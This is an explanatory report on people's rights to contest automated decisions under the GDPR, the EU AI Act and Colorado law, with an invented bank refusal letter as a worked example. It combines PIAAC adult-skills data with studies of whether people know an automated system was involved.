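# Whether ordinary people can supervise and contest AI decisions that affect them

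## The rights people have and the steps of a challenge

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use AI and other automated systems to decide whom to lend to, insure, hire or pay, or to advise the staff who decide. An automated decision is a decision about a person that such a system makes or significantly shapes. That person is the affected person, and the organisation that uses the system is the deployer. Some of these decisions are wrong. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, by the ethicist Peter Douglas (2025), lists flawed systems, including welfare fraud detection in Amsterdam and the UK, a Japanese system that wrongly flagged families for child abuse investigations, and one in the Indian state of Telangana that denied food subsidies to poor residents. The European Union and the US state of Colorado have responded partly by giving affected people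 rights to know that a system was involved, to get an explanation and to challenge the result. The value of these rights depends on how many people can use them.

Take an invented example. Someone asks a bank for a higher credit limit and receives this letter:

> We cannot raise your credit limit. An automated system assessed your application. Your score is 48, and we require at least 50. Your debt payments of 1,032 a month are 43% of your monthly income of 2,400, and our limit is 40%. You have 30 days from the date of this letter to appeal.

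The percentage is right for the figures given, but one of the figures is wrong. The bank's records still include payments of 120 a month on a loan the applicant has already repaid. Without them, the payments come to 912 a month, which is 38% of income and inside the limit, so the second ground for refusal no longer holds. The first may still hold, since nothing in the letter shows what goes into the score or whether the repaid loan lowered it.

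### Contesting, recourse and oversight

Contesting a decision means demanding that the deployer change it because it is wrong or unjustified. The applicant does this by pointing to the repaid loan. Recourse means getting a better decision by changing one's own circumstances, without overturning the original one. The debt limit is 40 per cent of 2,400, or 960, so the applicant could meet it by cutting payments by 72 a month. A helpful bank might advise this, and its arithmetic would be correct, but the applicant would be paying to make up for the bank's error.

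Many explanations of automated decisions are counterfactual, meaning they state what would have had to be different for the result to change. This suits them better to recourse than to contesting, but a counterfactual can also expose an injustice instead of offering useful advice. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) retells a case from the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, in which a lender's system rejected a Finnish man. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

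Oversight means watching how a system behaves, with the power to correct or stop it. It covers the system's decisions as a whole, while a challenge concerns a single decision, and different people are in a position to do each.

The affected person knows only their own case. The applicant knows that the loan has been repaid, but not how the score works or how other customers fared. Trained staff watch the system for the deployer. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These staff see many files and can override a result, but they have no reason to suspect that the loan was repaid unless the records conflict or somebody tells them. The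 public, which here means journalists, researchers, campaign groups and voters, watches the system as a whole, including whom it refuses, how often it errs and whether anyone should be using it. Without seeing this applicant's file, a reporter could show that the bank's system keeps counting repaid loans as outstanding.

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that the people who run their AI systems had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since a 2026 amendment, organisations need only support the development of that literacy and need not guarantee any particular level, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Both versions of the duty cover the people who operate the system, so the people affected by its decisions get rights but no training.

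### Rights under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, contains the main rights to challenge. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Article 15 adds a right of access to one's own data and, for decisions of this kind, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

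The word "solely" leaves a large gap in Article 22, because a deployer can have an employee approve each result and argue that the article no longer applies. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract. If the bank in the example buys its score of 48 from an agency and refuses anyone below 50, the agency cannot avoid Article 22 by arguing that the bank made the decision.

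The Court considered what an explanation must convey in a case about a phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as not creditworthy. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in October 2019, but it still gave no further information, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The information the agency had disclosed suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An expert appointed by the next court listed what CK would need: the personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information,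 the agency would also have to supply other scores it had produced by the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice of the EU took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), reading Article 15 as a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let people understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not concise enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, might be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must hand the material to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

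CK's expert wanted CK to be able to test the explanation, but the Court's standard only lets people understand it. Where the proof lies in trade secrets or other people's data, they depend on an authority to examine it for them. The Court also placed checking whether the data are correct under the general right of access to those data, not under the right to an explanation. A bank could therefore satisfy the Court's suggestion by telling the applicant "you would have met the debt limit at 960 a month", without revealing the repaid loan. To find that loan, the applicant would have to make a further request for the list of loans that add up to 1,032.

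Whether complex systems can meet even the Court's standard is in dispute. Douglas thinks they cannot, because the methods engineers use to explain a complex model after the fact only approximate what it did. The explanation may therefore be wrong, or earn trust it does not deserve. Douglas would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to follow step by step. The Dutch regulator's draft, published for consultation in April 2026, partly supports this view. It relies on research that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Under the draft, organisations should work out whether they can explain an opaque model before they deploy it, and should not rely on asking a language model to explain its own answer. In the bank's letter, anyone can follow the 40% rule, so the dispute affects only the score of 48, which might come from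 a model that the bank itself cannot explain.

The draft is more specific than the Court about what an explanation must contain. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), its central distinction is between general and specific explanations. Organisations must give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the kinds of data the system may use and their overall weight. On request, they must also explain which data they used in the person's case, how much each factor weighed, any intermediate scores, and how all of this led to the result. The regulator recommends a short overview with more detail a click away, and it wants organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. An organisation may shorten an explanation to protect a secret or because it fears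 people will game the system, but it must still give one and admit that it withheld something. The draft is not yet binding. In its session at the privacy conference CPDP, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the regulator promised the guidance for later in 2026.

### The AI Act and the two omnibus laws

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR misses, because it also applies when a human decides with a system's help. As the compliance firm Prighter reproduces it in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the article applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.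 "High-risk" mostly refers to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, hiring, education and access to public benefits.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the law changed, but on the plainest reading it covers no systems until 2 December 2027. The change came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI half of the "digital omnibus", a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The regulation leaves the wording of Article 86 alone. As the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, it postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it covers high-risk systems, and the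 rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed sections. Staff oversight under Article 14 and the deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell people about the system are postponed to the same date.

Even then, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could keep it outside Article 86 indefinitely. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems intended for their use comply.

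The other half of the omnibus concerns the GDPR and is not yet law. The Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate one. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The governments announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still had to negotiate with the Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Articles 15 and 22 keep their present wording until those negotiations finish.

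### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before its duties began. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output that materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), deployers must give notice when a person encounters the system, and must send a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. People may request their data, have factual errors corrected and ask for meaningful human review.

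Colorado's law is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because a decision can still fall under it when a human signs off, but it gives people weaker means of challenging the outcome. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), deployers owe human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a link or a posted notice can satisfy the first duty to inform. It adds that fraud prevention is exempt, so a person blocked by a fraud filter may have no rights under the act. People cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The attorney general also has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what the notice after an adverse outcome must contain.

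### The five steps

A challenge under any of these laws follows the same steps. The affected person finds out that a system was involved, understands the decision, shows that something in it is wrong, files an appeal (any formal request to have the decision looked at again) and gets a review. The laws support some of these steps better than others.

| Step | GDPR | AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
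| Find out | Articles 13 to 15 | Article 26, from December 2027 | Notice at the point of contact and after an adverse outcome |
| Understand | Article 15(1)(h) | Article 86 | Description of the system's role |
| Show an error | Copy of the data (Article 15), correction (Article 16) | Nothing | Access to data and correction |
| File | Right to contest (Article 22) | Only a complaint to an authority (Article 85) | Request for reconsideration |
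| Be reviewed | Human intervention (Article 22) | Nothing | Human review, where commercially reasonable |

Under the AI Act, a person can ask why a decision was made but has no right to ask the deployer for a different one. The laws also repeatedly use the word "meaningful" without defining it in a way an ordinary user could apply, so it helps to spell out what the word would require at each step.

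A notice is meaningful when it tells people about the decision, the system and their options while they can still act. A privacy statement they accepted months earlier does not do that. People also need to know that they have rights. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents described by PPC Land, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention. The bank's letter does fairly well here because it mentions the system and the appeal in two short sentences.

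Understanding should mean that applicants can say in their own words which facts decided the case and what the bank compared them with. The Court of Justice tied the explanation to this understanding, reasoning that people cannot make full use of a right to contest a decision unless they first understand the reasons for it. The Dutch draft gives two example explanations. The first gives a high score on "FEAT_1_V.0.1" as the reason for the rejection. The improved version explains that the loan application was rejected and that the amount requested weighed most heavily. The second is far better, but it still gives no threshold, so the applicant cannot judge how close the decision was.

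To show an error in the total of 1,032, the applicant needs a list of the loans it includes. Under the GDPR, an organisation has a month to answer an access request, and may take two more if the request is complex. An applicant who asks for the records on the day the letter arrives may therefore receive them as the 30-day window closes, or two months later. For this step to be meaningful, the bank would have to send the list with the letter or pause the 30-day window until it answers the request. Some errors are not in the applicant's own data. If the fault is in the rule, as it was for the Finnish borrower, a bank statement won't prove it.

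To file a challenge, a person has to meet a deadline, send it to a given address or fill in a form, and usually write an argument and attach evidence. Article 22 of the GDPR sets no time limit or format, so the bank chose the 30-day limit in its letter. A meaningful route would accept "I have repaid this loan" with one document as proof, and would not expect the applicant to cite a GDPR article.

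The review is meaningful only if a person with the authority to change the result looks at the new evidence. In this case, the review would have to cover both grounds for refusal. A reviewer who only corrected 43% to 38% could still refuse the applicant and truthfully cite the score of 48. The bank has to recalculate that score without the repaid loan before anyone can know whether the refusal was right.

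## How many adults have the reading, number and problem-solving skills a challenge needs

An applicant who wants to contest the bank's refusal has to read the letter, work with its figures and find out how to appeal. The broadest evidence on how many adults can do such things comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs about once a decade. Researchers usually call it PIAAC, after the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. PIAAC has no questions about automated decisions, but the OECD describes what adults at each score can typically do. Anyone can compare a letter's demands with those descriptions and look up how many adults reach the required level.

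### How the survey works

In 2022 and 2023, interviewers visited people aged 16 to 65 at home, asked about their background and gave them a tablet with tasks to solve. About 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies took part, representing 673 million people, according to the OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills to other international adult skills surveys*.

The tasks cover three domains. Literacy means finding, understanding and judging information in written texts. Numeracy means using and reasoning with mathematical information in everyday situations. Adaptive problem solving means reaching a goal when the method is not obvious at first and the situation may change.

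The OECD places people and tasks on the same scale, from 0 to 500. Its *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines a person's score as the difficulty at which they have a 67% chance of solving a task. Somebody who scores 300 in literacy has a 67% chance of solving a task of difficulty 300, a 95% chance at difficulty 250 and a 28% chance at difficulty 350.

The OECD then divides the scale into levels, most of them 50 points wide. A person at the bottom of a level succeeds at about 50% of the tasks at that level, and a person in the middle at about 67%. An adult "at Level 2" may therefore fail a Level 2 task one time in three. Two older surveys that PIAAC builds on required a success rate of 80% instead of 67%. By that standard, based on the OECD's table of success rates, an adult would need a literacy score of about 289, well inside Level 3, to count as able to do a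 typical Level 2 task. The difference matters for a challenge because an applicant who misreads the deadline once can lose the appeal.

### What adults at each level can do

At Level 1 in literacy, adults can find information on a single page when the question points to it clearly and there is little competing information. In numeracy, they can do basic arithmetic with whole numbers and money and handle common percentages such as 25% and 50%, according to the survey's reader's companion, *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (OECD, 2024). In problem solving, they can deal with one clearly stated goal and one or two sources of information.

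Adults at Level 2 can read longer texts, find their way around a simple website with several pages, and draw small inferences. They can do calculations with several steps, including ones with less common percentages, and solve problems that take several steps towards a single goal. In one Level 2 task, they choose which of four ways of travelling best meets a list of requirements.

Level 3 readers can compare information from several pages or sources, even when the sources conflict, and set aside what is irrelevant. In numeracy, adults at this level can decide for themselves how to use figures and check whether a conclusion follows from the data. In problem solving, they can pursue several goals at once and change their approach when conditions change.

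The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the share of adults at each level, averaged across the participating OECD countries.

| Level and score | Literacy | Numeracy | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 (under 176) | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Level 1 (176 to 225) | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| Level 2 (226 to 275) | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
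| Level 3 (276 to 325) | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| Level 4 (326 to 375) | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% (326 and above) |
| Level 5 (376 and above) | 1.1% | 1.7% | No such level |

The average scores are 260 in literacy, 263 in numeracy and 251 in problem solving, so the average adult is at Level 2 in all three. About a third of adults reach Level 3 in problem solving, compared with more than 40% in literacy and numeracy.

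### Who has low skills

Across the participating OECD countries, 31% of adults have low foundational skills, meaning they score at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* gives 13% for Japan, 24% for England, 37% for the United States and 61% for Chile.

Two in three of these adults, or about a fifth of all adults, are weak in both literacy and numeracy, according to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026). The Luxembourg portal lifelong-learning.lu reports in *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?* (2025) that 18% of adults are weak in all three domains. For them, every part of a challenge is hard. Another 13% are weak in only one or two domains, and help with the right part might be enough for them.

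The skills people lack vary by country. The OECD found that in Canada, England, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and the United States, more than one in five adults with low foundational skills are weak in numeracy but have medium literacy. In Austria, Singapore and the Baltic states, more than one in four of these adults are weak only in literacy. Language explains some of this, as 54% of adults in Singapore and 20% in Austria reported a first language other than the language of the test. A bank in England would probably help more people by doing the arithmetic for them, while a bank in Austria would probably help more by offering the letter in other languages.

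Low skills are more common among older, less educated and foreign-born adults. The OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* gives these shares:

- 43% of people aged 55 to 65 have low foundational skills, against 24% of those aged 16 to 25.
- 54% of people who did not finish upper secondary school have them, against 16% of graduates.
- 52% of foreign-born adults have them, against 27% of native-born adults.

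Men and women are equally likely to have low foundational skills. The differences by birthplace partly reflect education and language. When the OECD compared people alike in both, it found no significant gap between foreign-born and native-born adults in several countries, including the United States and Ireland.

These patterns are too weak for a deployer to pick out the people who need help. The OECD trained two statistical models to identify adults with low skills from their education, job, parents' education, language and other traits. Given one adult with low skills and one without, the models identified the low-skilled adult 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Education alone gives about 70%. The OECD also describes a group of "unexpected underperformers", who have low skills although their background doesn't suggest it. A bank that sent a simpler letter only to customers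 without a degree would miss them, so sending everybody the simpler letter is safer.

Most adults with low foundational skills can understand basic sentences and manage a short letter, but they read slowly and with effort, so a long letter tires them.

### What changed in a decade

The share of adults with low foundational skills rose significantly in 11 of the 27 countries that took part in both rounds of the survey, and fell significantly only in Denmark and Finland. In seven of the 11, including Austria, Korea and Poland, the rise was around ten percentage points or more.

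Part of the rise comes from these countries' populations having aged and now including more people born abroad. When the OECD reweighted the new results to match the earlier mix of age, gender and migration background, seven countries showed a significant fall, including Canada, England, Norway and Sweden. Austria's increase shrank from about ten points to about six. The adjustment made almost no difference in Czechia, Hungary and the Slovak Republic, so skills there fell among comparable people.

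In 2023, unlike in the earlier round, the OECD also used more tasks to measure the weakest adults and included people who did not speak the survey's language well enough to take part in full. These people answered a short questionnaire in one of 43 languages, and the OECD estimated their scores from their background. They add 1.6 percentage points to the 31%. The OECD left them out when it compared the two rounds, but the change in tasks is still a reason for caution about small differences.

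The adjusted figures are useful for judging schools and adult education. The unadjusted share matters more to someone who writes letters to customers, because the letters go to the population as it is now.

### Matching the refusal letter to the levels

The first step in rating a task is to define what counts as completing it. The next is to compare the task with the published level descriptions and sample tasks on the features that make tasks hard, such as the length of the text, how many other details a reader could mistake for the answer, how closely the wording of the question matches the text, and how many steps and sources are involved. This comparison places the task at a level, and the share of adults at or above that level is a first estimate of how many can manage the task.

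**Finding the deadline.** The letter has 54 words and seven numbers, but only one is a length of time. In one of the easiest PIAAC literacy tasks, at 161 points, test-takers read a short text message from a bank and find how long a code is valid. In a harder one, at 215 points, they find one number in a bicycle rental brochure that contains several others. Finding "30 days" falls between these in difficulty, so Level 1 is a fair and slightly cautious rating. About 91% of adults are at Level 1 or above in literacy.

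To work out the last day of the 30-day appeal period, the applicant has to find the date on the letter and count forward, perhaps across the end of a month. The OECD lists calculations with time under Level 2 in numeracy, so this step lowers the share of adults with the needed skills to 75%. The bank could remove the step by printing the last date for an appeal.

To confirm that 1,032 is 43% of 2,400, the applicant can divide 1,032 by 2,400, or start from 10%, which is 240, and build up. Because 43% is not a common percentage like 25% or 50%, the task belongs at Level 2 in numeracy, which 75% of adults reach. Working out what happens without the repaid loan could put it at Level 3, because the applicant must subtract 120, find the new percentage and compare it with 40%. Level 4 seems too high, even though the OECD lists "calculate and interpret rates and ratios" there and debt as a share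 of income is a ratio. Tasks at that level usually require people to devise their own strategy in an unfamiliar setting, whereas the letter supplies both figures and the limit.

The sentence about the score is much easier to read. Even adults below Level 1 can pick out the larger of two whole numbers, so almost every reader can see that 48 is less than 50. But the letter doesn't explain the score, so this is the reason for refusal that the applicant can do least about.

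**Combining the letter with a web page and a form.** The letter does not explain how to appeal, so the applicant may have to find the right page on the bank's website, work out which documents the bank wants, and fill in a form with details from the letter. Combining information from several sources is typical of Level 3 in literacy, which about 43% of adults reach. Finding out how to order a cart on a six-page recycling website is a task that scores 270, near the top of Level 2, because the answer is on a page of frequently asked questions and the page names give little clue to where to look. The appeal requires more, since the applicant also has to carry details from one document to another.

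Website design makes a large difference here. In one problem-solving task, people have to return an item they bought online. The website has a tab called "Returns", which leads to a page with a single button to press. The task's difficulty score is only 170, below Level 1. The recycling task uses a different scale, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a tab called "Appeal a decision" could help the bank's customers.

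### From levels to success rates

Counting everyone at or above a level is a rough method. It treats a person at the bottom of Level 2 as certain to succeed at a Level 2 task and a person just below as certain to fail, although their chances are almost the same. The OECD's tables allow a better estimate, because they give the chance of success on tasks of each level for people with different scores. The tables include scores of 150, 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400, which serve well enough as typical scores for the six levels. Multiplying the share of adults at each level by their chance of success, and adding up the results, gives an average success rate. For a Level 2 numeracy task, such as checking the percentage, the calculation is:

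(8.6% × 0.05) + (16.3% × 0.26) + (30.6% × 0.68) + (30.6% × 0.93) + (12.2% × 0.99) + (1.7% × 1.00) ≈ 68%

The table shows both estimates for the three tasks, and how they change if a task is one level harder than it looks.

| Task | Rating | Adults at that level or above | Average success rate | If one level harder: adults at that level or above | If one level harder: average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
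| Find "30 days" | Literacy Level 1 | 91% | 84% | 74% | 67% |
| Check that 1,032 of 2,400 is 43% | Numeracy Level 2 | 75% | 68% | 45% | 49% |
| Combine the letter, a web page and a form | Literacy Level 3 | 43% | 47% | 12% | 18% |

Raising or lowering the required skill level by one changes the share of adults who meet it by 17 to 31 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many countries. The average success rate changes less, because some people below a level still succeed and some above it fail. Under both methods, the appeal procedure is the hardest part of the letter, and a large minority of adults would get the percentage wrong.

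The result also depends on which skill domain is used. Finding the right page and completing the form is also a problem-solving task. Only 32% of adults reach Level 3 in that domain, and the average success rate at that level is 43%.

An applicant has to succeed at all three tasks. If success at each were independent, the three rates would multiply to about 27%. The share who manage all three should be higher, because people who read well also tend to calculate well, but it cannot exceed the 47% for the hardest task. If the bank simplified its website and form enough to bring that task down to Level 2, the range would rise to between 38% and 67%.

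These are averages across OECD countries. The percentage check needs numeracy above Level 1, which 90% of adults reach in Japan and 44% in Chile. *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)* (Wheater, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21% of adults in England score at or below Level 1, so 79% reach the level needed.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The ratings are judgements, because the OECD derives the difficulty of its tasks from how real test-takers did on them, and nobody has given those test-takers this letter. The published descriptions also sum up whole groups of tasks, so two careful people could rate the same sentence a level apart. A bank could easily check the ratings by giving the letter to a few dozen customers and asking them for the last date to appeal and the reason for the refusal.

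The skills of people who receive refusals differ from those of adults overall, depending on the type of decision. About 30% of adults with low foundational skills are outside the labour market, compared with 19% of those with medium skills, and those who work earn about $5 an hour less. A system that checks benefit claims for fraud therefore probably affects people with below-average skills, while one that screens applicants for senior jobs probably affects people with above-average skills.

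PIAAC leaves out everyone over 65. Adults aged 55 to 65 already have the lowest average scores in most countries, so a survey that included older people would probably find a larger share with low skills. The gap between age groups reflects differences in schooling as well as ageing, so it would be wrong to assume that scores keep falling at the same rate after 65. But pensioners also apply for loans, insurance and benefits, and the estimates above are probably too high for them.

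The survey's response rates ranged from 27% to 73% across countries, and England's was 38%. If people who find reading difficult were more likely to refuse, the survey would overstate skills. It can also understate them, because it tests people in the languages each country chose. Among the adults who could answer only the short questionnaire, 91% were born abroad and almost a third had qualifications beyond upper secondary school. Many of them might understand the bank's letter well in their first language, but they would still have to deal with it in the language the bank used.

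The survey does not measure knowledge of the law or of AI. A person at Level 4 in literacy may not know that Article 15 of the GDPR gives access to the list of loans, or that an automated score can rest on outdated records, and a person at Level 1 may know exactly how to complain to a bank after years of doing so. The estimates therefore cover only the general skills a challenge needs, and they do not show whether people who have never heard of their rights would begin one.

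The largest difference between the test and real life makes the test understate how many adults could complete a challenge. PIAAC measures what people can do alone, in one sitting, with tasks they have never seen. The applicant has 30 days and can ask a relative, an adviser or an AI assistant what the letter means. With such help, someone at Level 1 could complete a challenge they could not manage alone. The shares in the table are best read as the proportion of adults who would not need help. Deployers should make help easy to find for the rest.

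### Whether people know when they need help

People ask for help only if they realise that they need it. PIAAC has some evidence on this, because it asked people after the tasks what share they thought they had got right. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) compared the estimates of 10,455 Canadian adults with their measured scores.

About 69% of adults believed they had solved more than three-fifths of the tasks. Confidence rose with skill, and a person whose overall score was one standard deviation higher had about four times the odds of placing themselves in a higher band. But adults with similar scores often chose different bands. Among people with the same scores, women had about half the odds men had of choosing a higher band.

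Das and colleagues predicted each person's self-rating from their score and counted as over-confident the people who exceeded the prediction by the most. They set the cut-off so that about 10% would qualify, so that figure does not show how many Canadians overrate themselves. Over-confidence was equally common at every skill level, as expected from a method that compares people with others who have the same score. The results can still be used to compare other groups. About 14.6% of men with a bachelor's degree were over-confident, compared with 5.3% of women aged 55 and over who had not gone beyond lower secondary school.

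This suggests two risks for a challenge. A confident graduate may misread the letter and never ask anyone to check. A woman who reads it correctly may doubt herself and accept a refusal she had good reason to contest. The data don't directly show either risk, since the survey did not observe anyone seeking help or giving up, and Das and colleagues use over-confidence about a test only as a stand-in for trusting AI too much.

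The sample also misses many low-scoring adults, who matter most here. Adults who never reached the question about their own performance scored an average of 233, against 274 for those who did. For about a third of the sample in each domain, scores were estimated from people's backgrounds rather than from tasks they had solved, which makes the link between confidence and skill look weaker than it is.

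In the main study of *Conditional Endorsement*, Das and colleagues used a language model to simulate 3,200 people with PIAAC profiles and asked them to rate the policies in Canada's national AI strategy. Simulated people who had never used a digital device rarely expected to benefit. This result shows how the model portrays people with few digital skills and may only reflect its assumptions about them, so it is not evidence of what real adults can do with a refusal letter.

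## Finding out that an automated system was involved

The skills in the last section help only people who know there is something to challenge. Of the five steps, finding out is the most likely to fail without anyone noticing. A person who misses a deadline or fills in a form wrongly leaves a record with the deployer. People who never learn that a system was involved don't complain, so anyone counting complaints can mistake their silence for satisfaction.

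### Decisions that leave nothing to see

People are sometimes unaware that an automated system has made a decision about them. *New Research*, an article by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, mentions software that advertises job openings only to certain groups. People outside those groups do not see the advert and cannot know that it exists.

Ranking can have a similar effect once people have applied. If software places an application 400th out of 500 and the recruiter reads only the first 50, nobody has rejected the applicant, and perhaps nobody will write to them. Fortune's *Job seekers aren't imagining things* (2026) reports a survey by the testing company Criteria in which 53% of job seekers said an employer had "ghosted" them (stopped replying) within the past year, up from 38% in 2024. Fortune links the trend to a surge in applications, and much of the silence may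 have nothing to do with ranking software. An applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether software was involved and has no refusal to appeal.

Other refusals do not mention an automated system. If the bank's letter left out the sentence "An automated system assessed your application", the applicant could still object to the repaid loan, because the letter gives the total of 1,032. But they would have less reason to ask how the bank arrived at the score of 48, and they might not realise that Article 22 of the GDPR entitles them to human intervention.

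### How many people know

Few people have heard of the AI systems most likely to make decisions about them. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 UK adults in late 2024 about eight uses of AI. Of these adults, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% had heard of police facial recognition. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The results were similar to those of the institute's 2022/23 survey, although public services had adopted more of these tools between the two surveys.

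People who have heard of a use also may not know whether it affected their own case. The institute did not ask people whether a loan or benefits system had ever assessed them, because it expected them to find this hard to say. The 24% may somewhat understate how many people would suspect a system was involved, since a person can know that banks use credit scores without thinking of them as AI. But the institute believes its sample contains too few people with weak digital skills, which could make the figure too high.

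Job seekers tend to suspect automation but know little for certain. *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), by the research agency Revealing Reality for the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reports on focus groups with 33 recent job applicants. Most assumed that employers commonly automate decisions, but none could recall seeing any information about it while applying. They guessed from clues, such as a very fast rejection or the same email from several employers. These clues are weak; an identical email, for example, shows only that the employer used a template. The researchers tried to recruit people with bad experiences of automated decisions, but could not be certain that any of them had been subject to one.

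The participants also tended to think that either a human or a machine made the decision at each stage, and did not at first consider that the two might work together. Someone who thinks this way could read "a recruiter makes the final decision" and conclude that software played no part, even if it chose which applications the recruiter saw.

In a 2026 survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 70% of candidates said nobody had told them beforehand that AI would evaluate them, and one in five found out only when the interview started, according to the trade publication HR Dive. These figures depend on what candidates noticed and remembered, so they may include people who received a notice but did not read it.

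Evidence from employers suggests that many notices would not have helped much anyway. For the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, more than 30 employers described their hiring tools to the regulator. The ICO concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and without all the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, most of the privacy information it reviewed was too vague, and employers often described their tools only in general terms or referred to a third party. Candidates could see that they were using an automated tool, such as an online test, but not necessarily that its result might be enough to reject them. The employers had volunteered, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

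### New York City's disclosure law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers who use it must commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish the results, and notify candidates. The law does not forbid biased tools, so it relies on job seekers to read the disclosures and avoid employers whose tools they distrust.

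*Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports, tested whether job seekers could find out that an automated system was involved. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After the researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask for corrections, the totals were 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City.

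At that rate, someone applying to 50 such employers could expect to find about two notices, and would spend up to 25 hours looking. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report. Most employers had probably posted neither, so these figures mainly show how much effort it takes to look for something that may not exist. When the students thought they had found an audit report, they were right 31% of the time, though the researchers had told them to record anything plausible. Employers had mixed the disclosures with privacy notices, diversity statements and financial reports. Some of the supposed notices were statements that the company did not use such tools.

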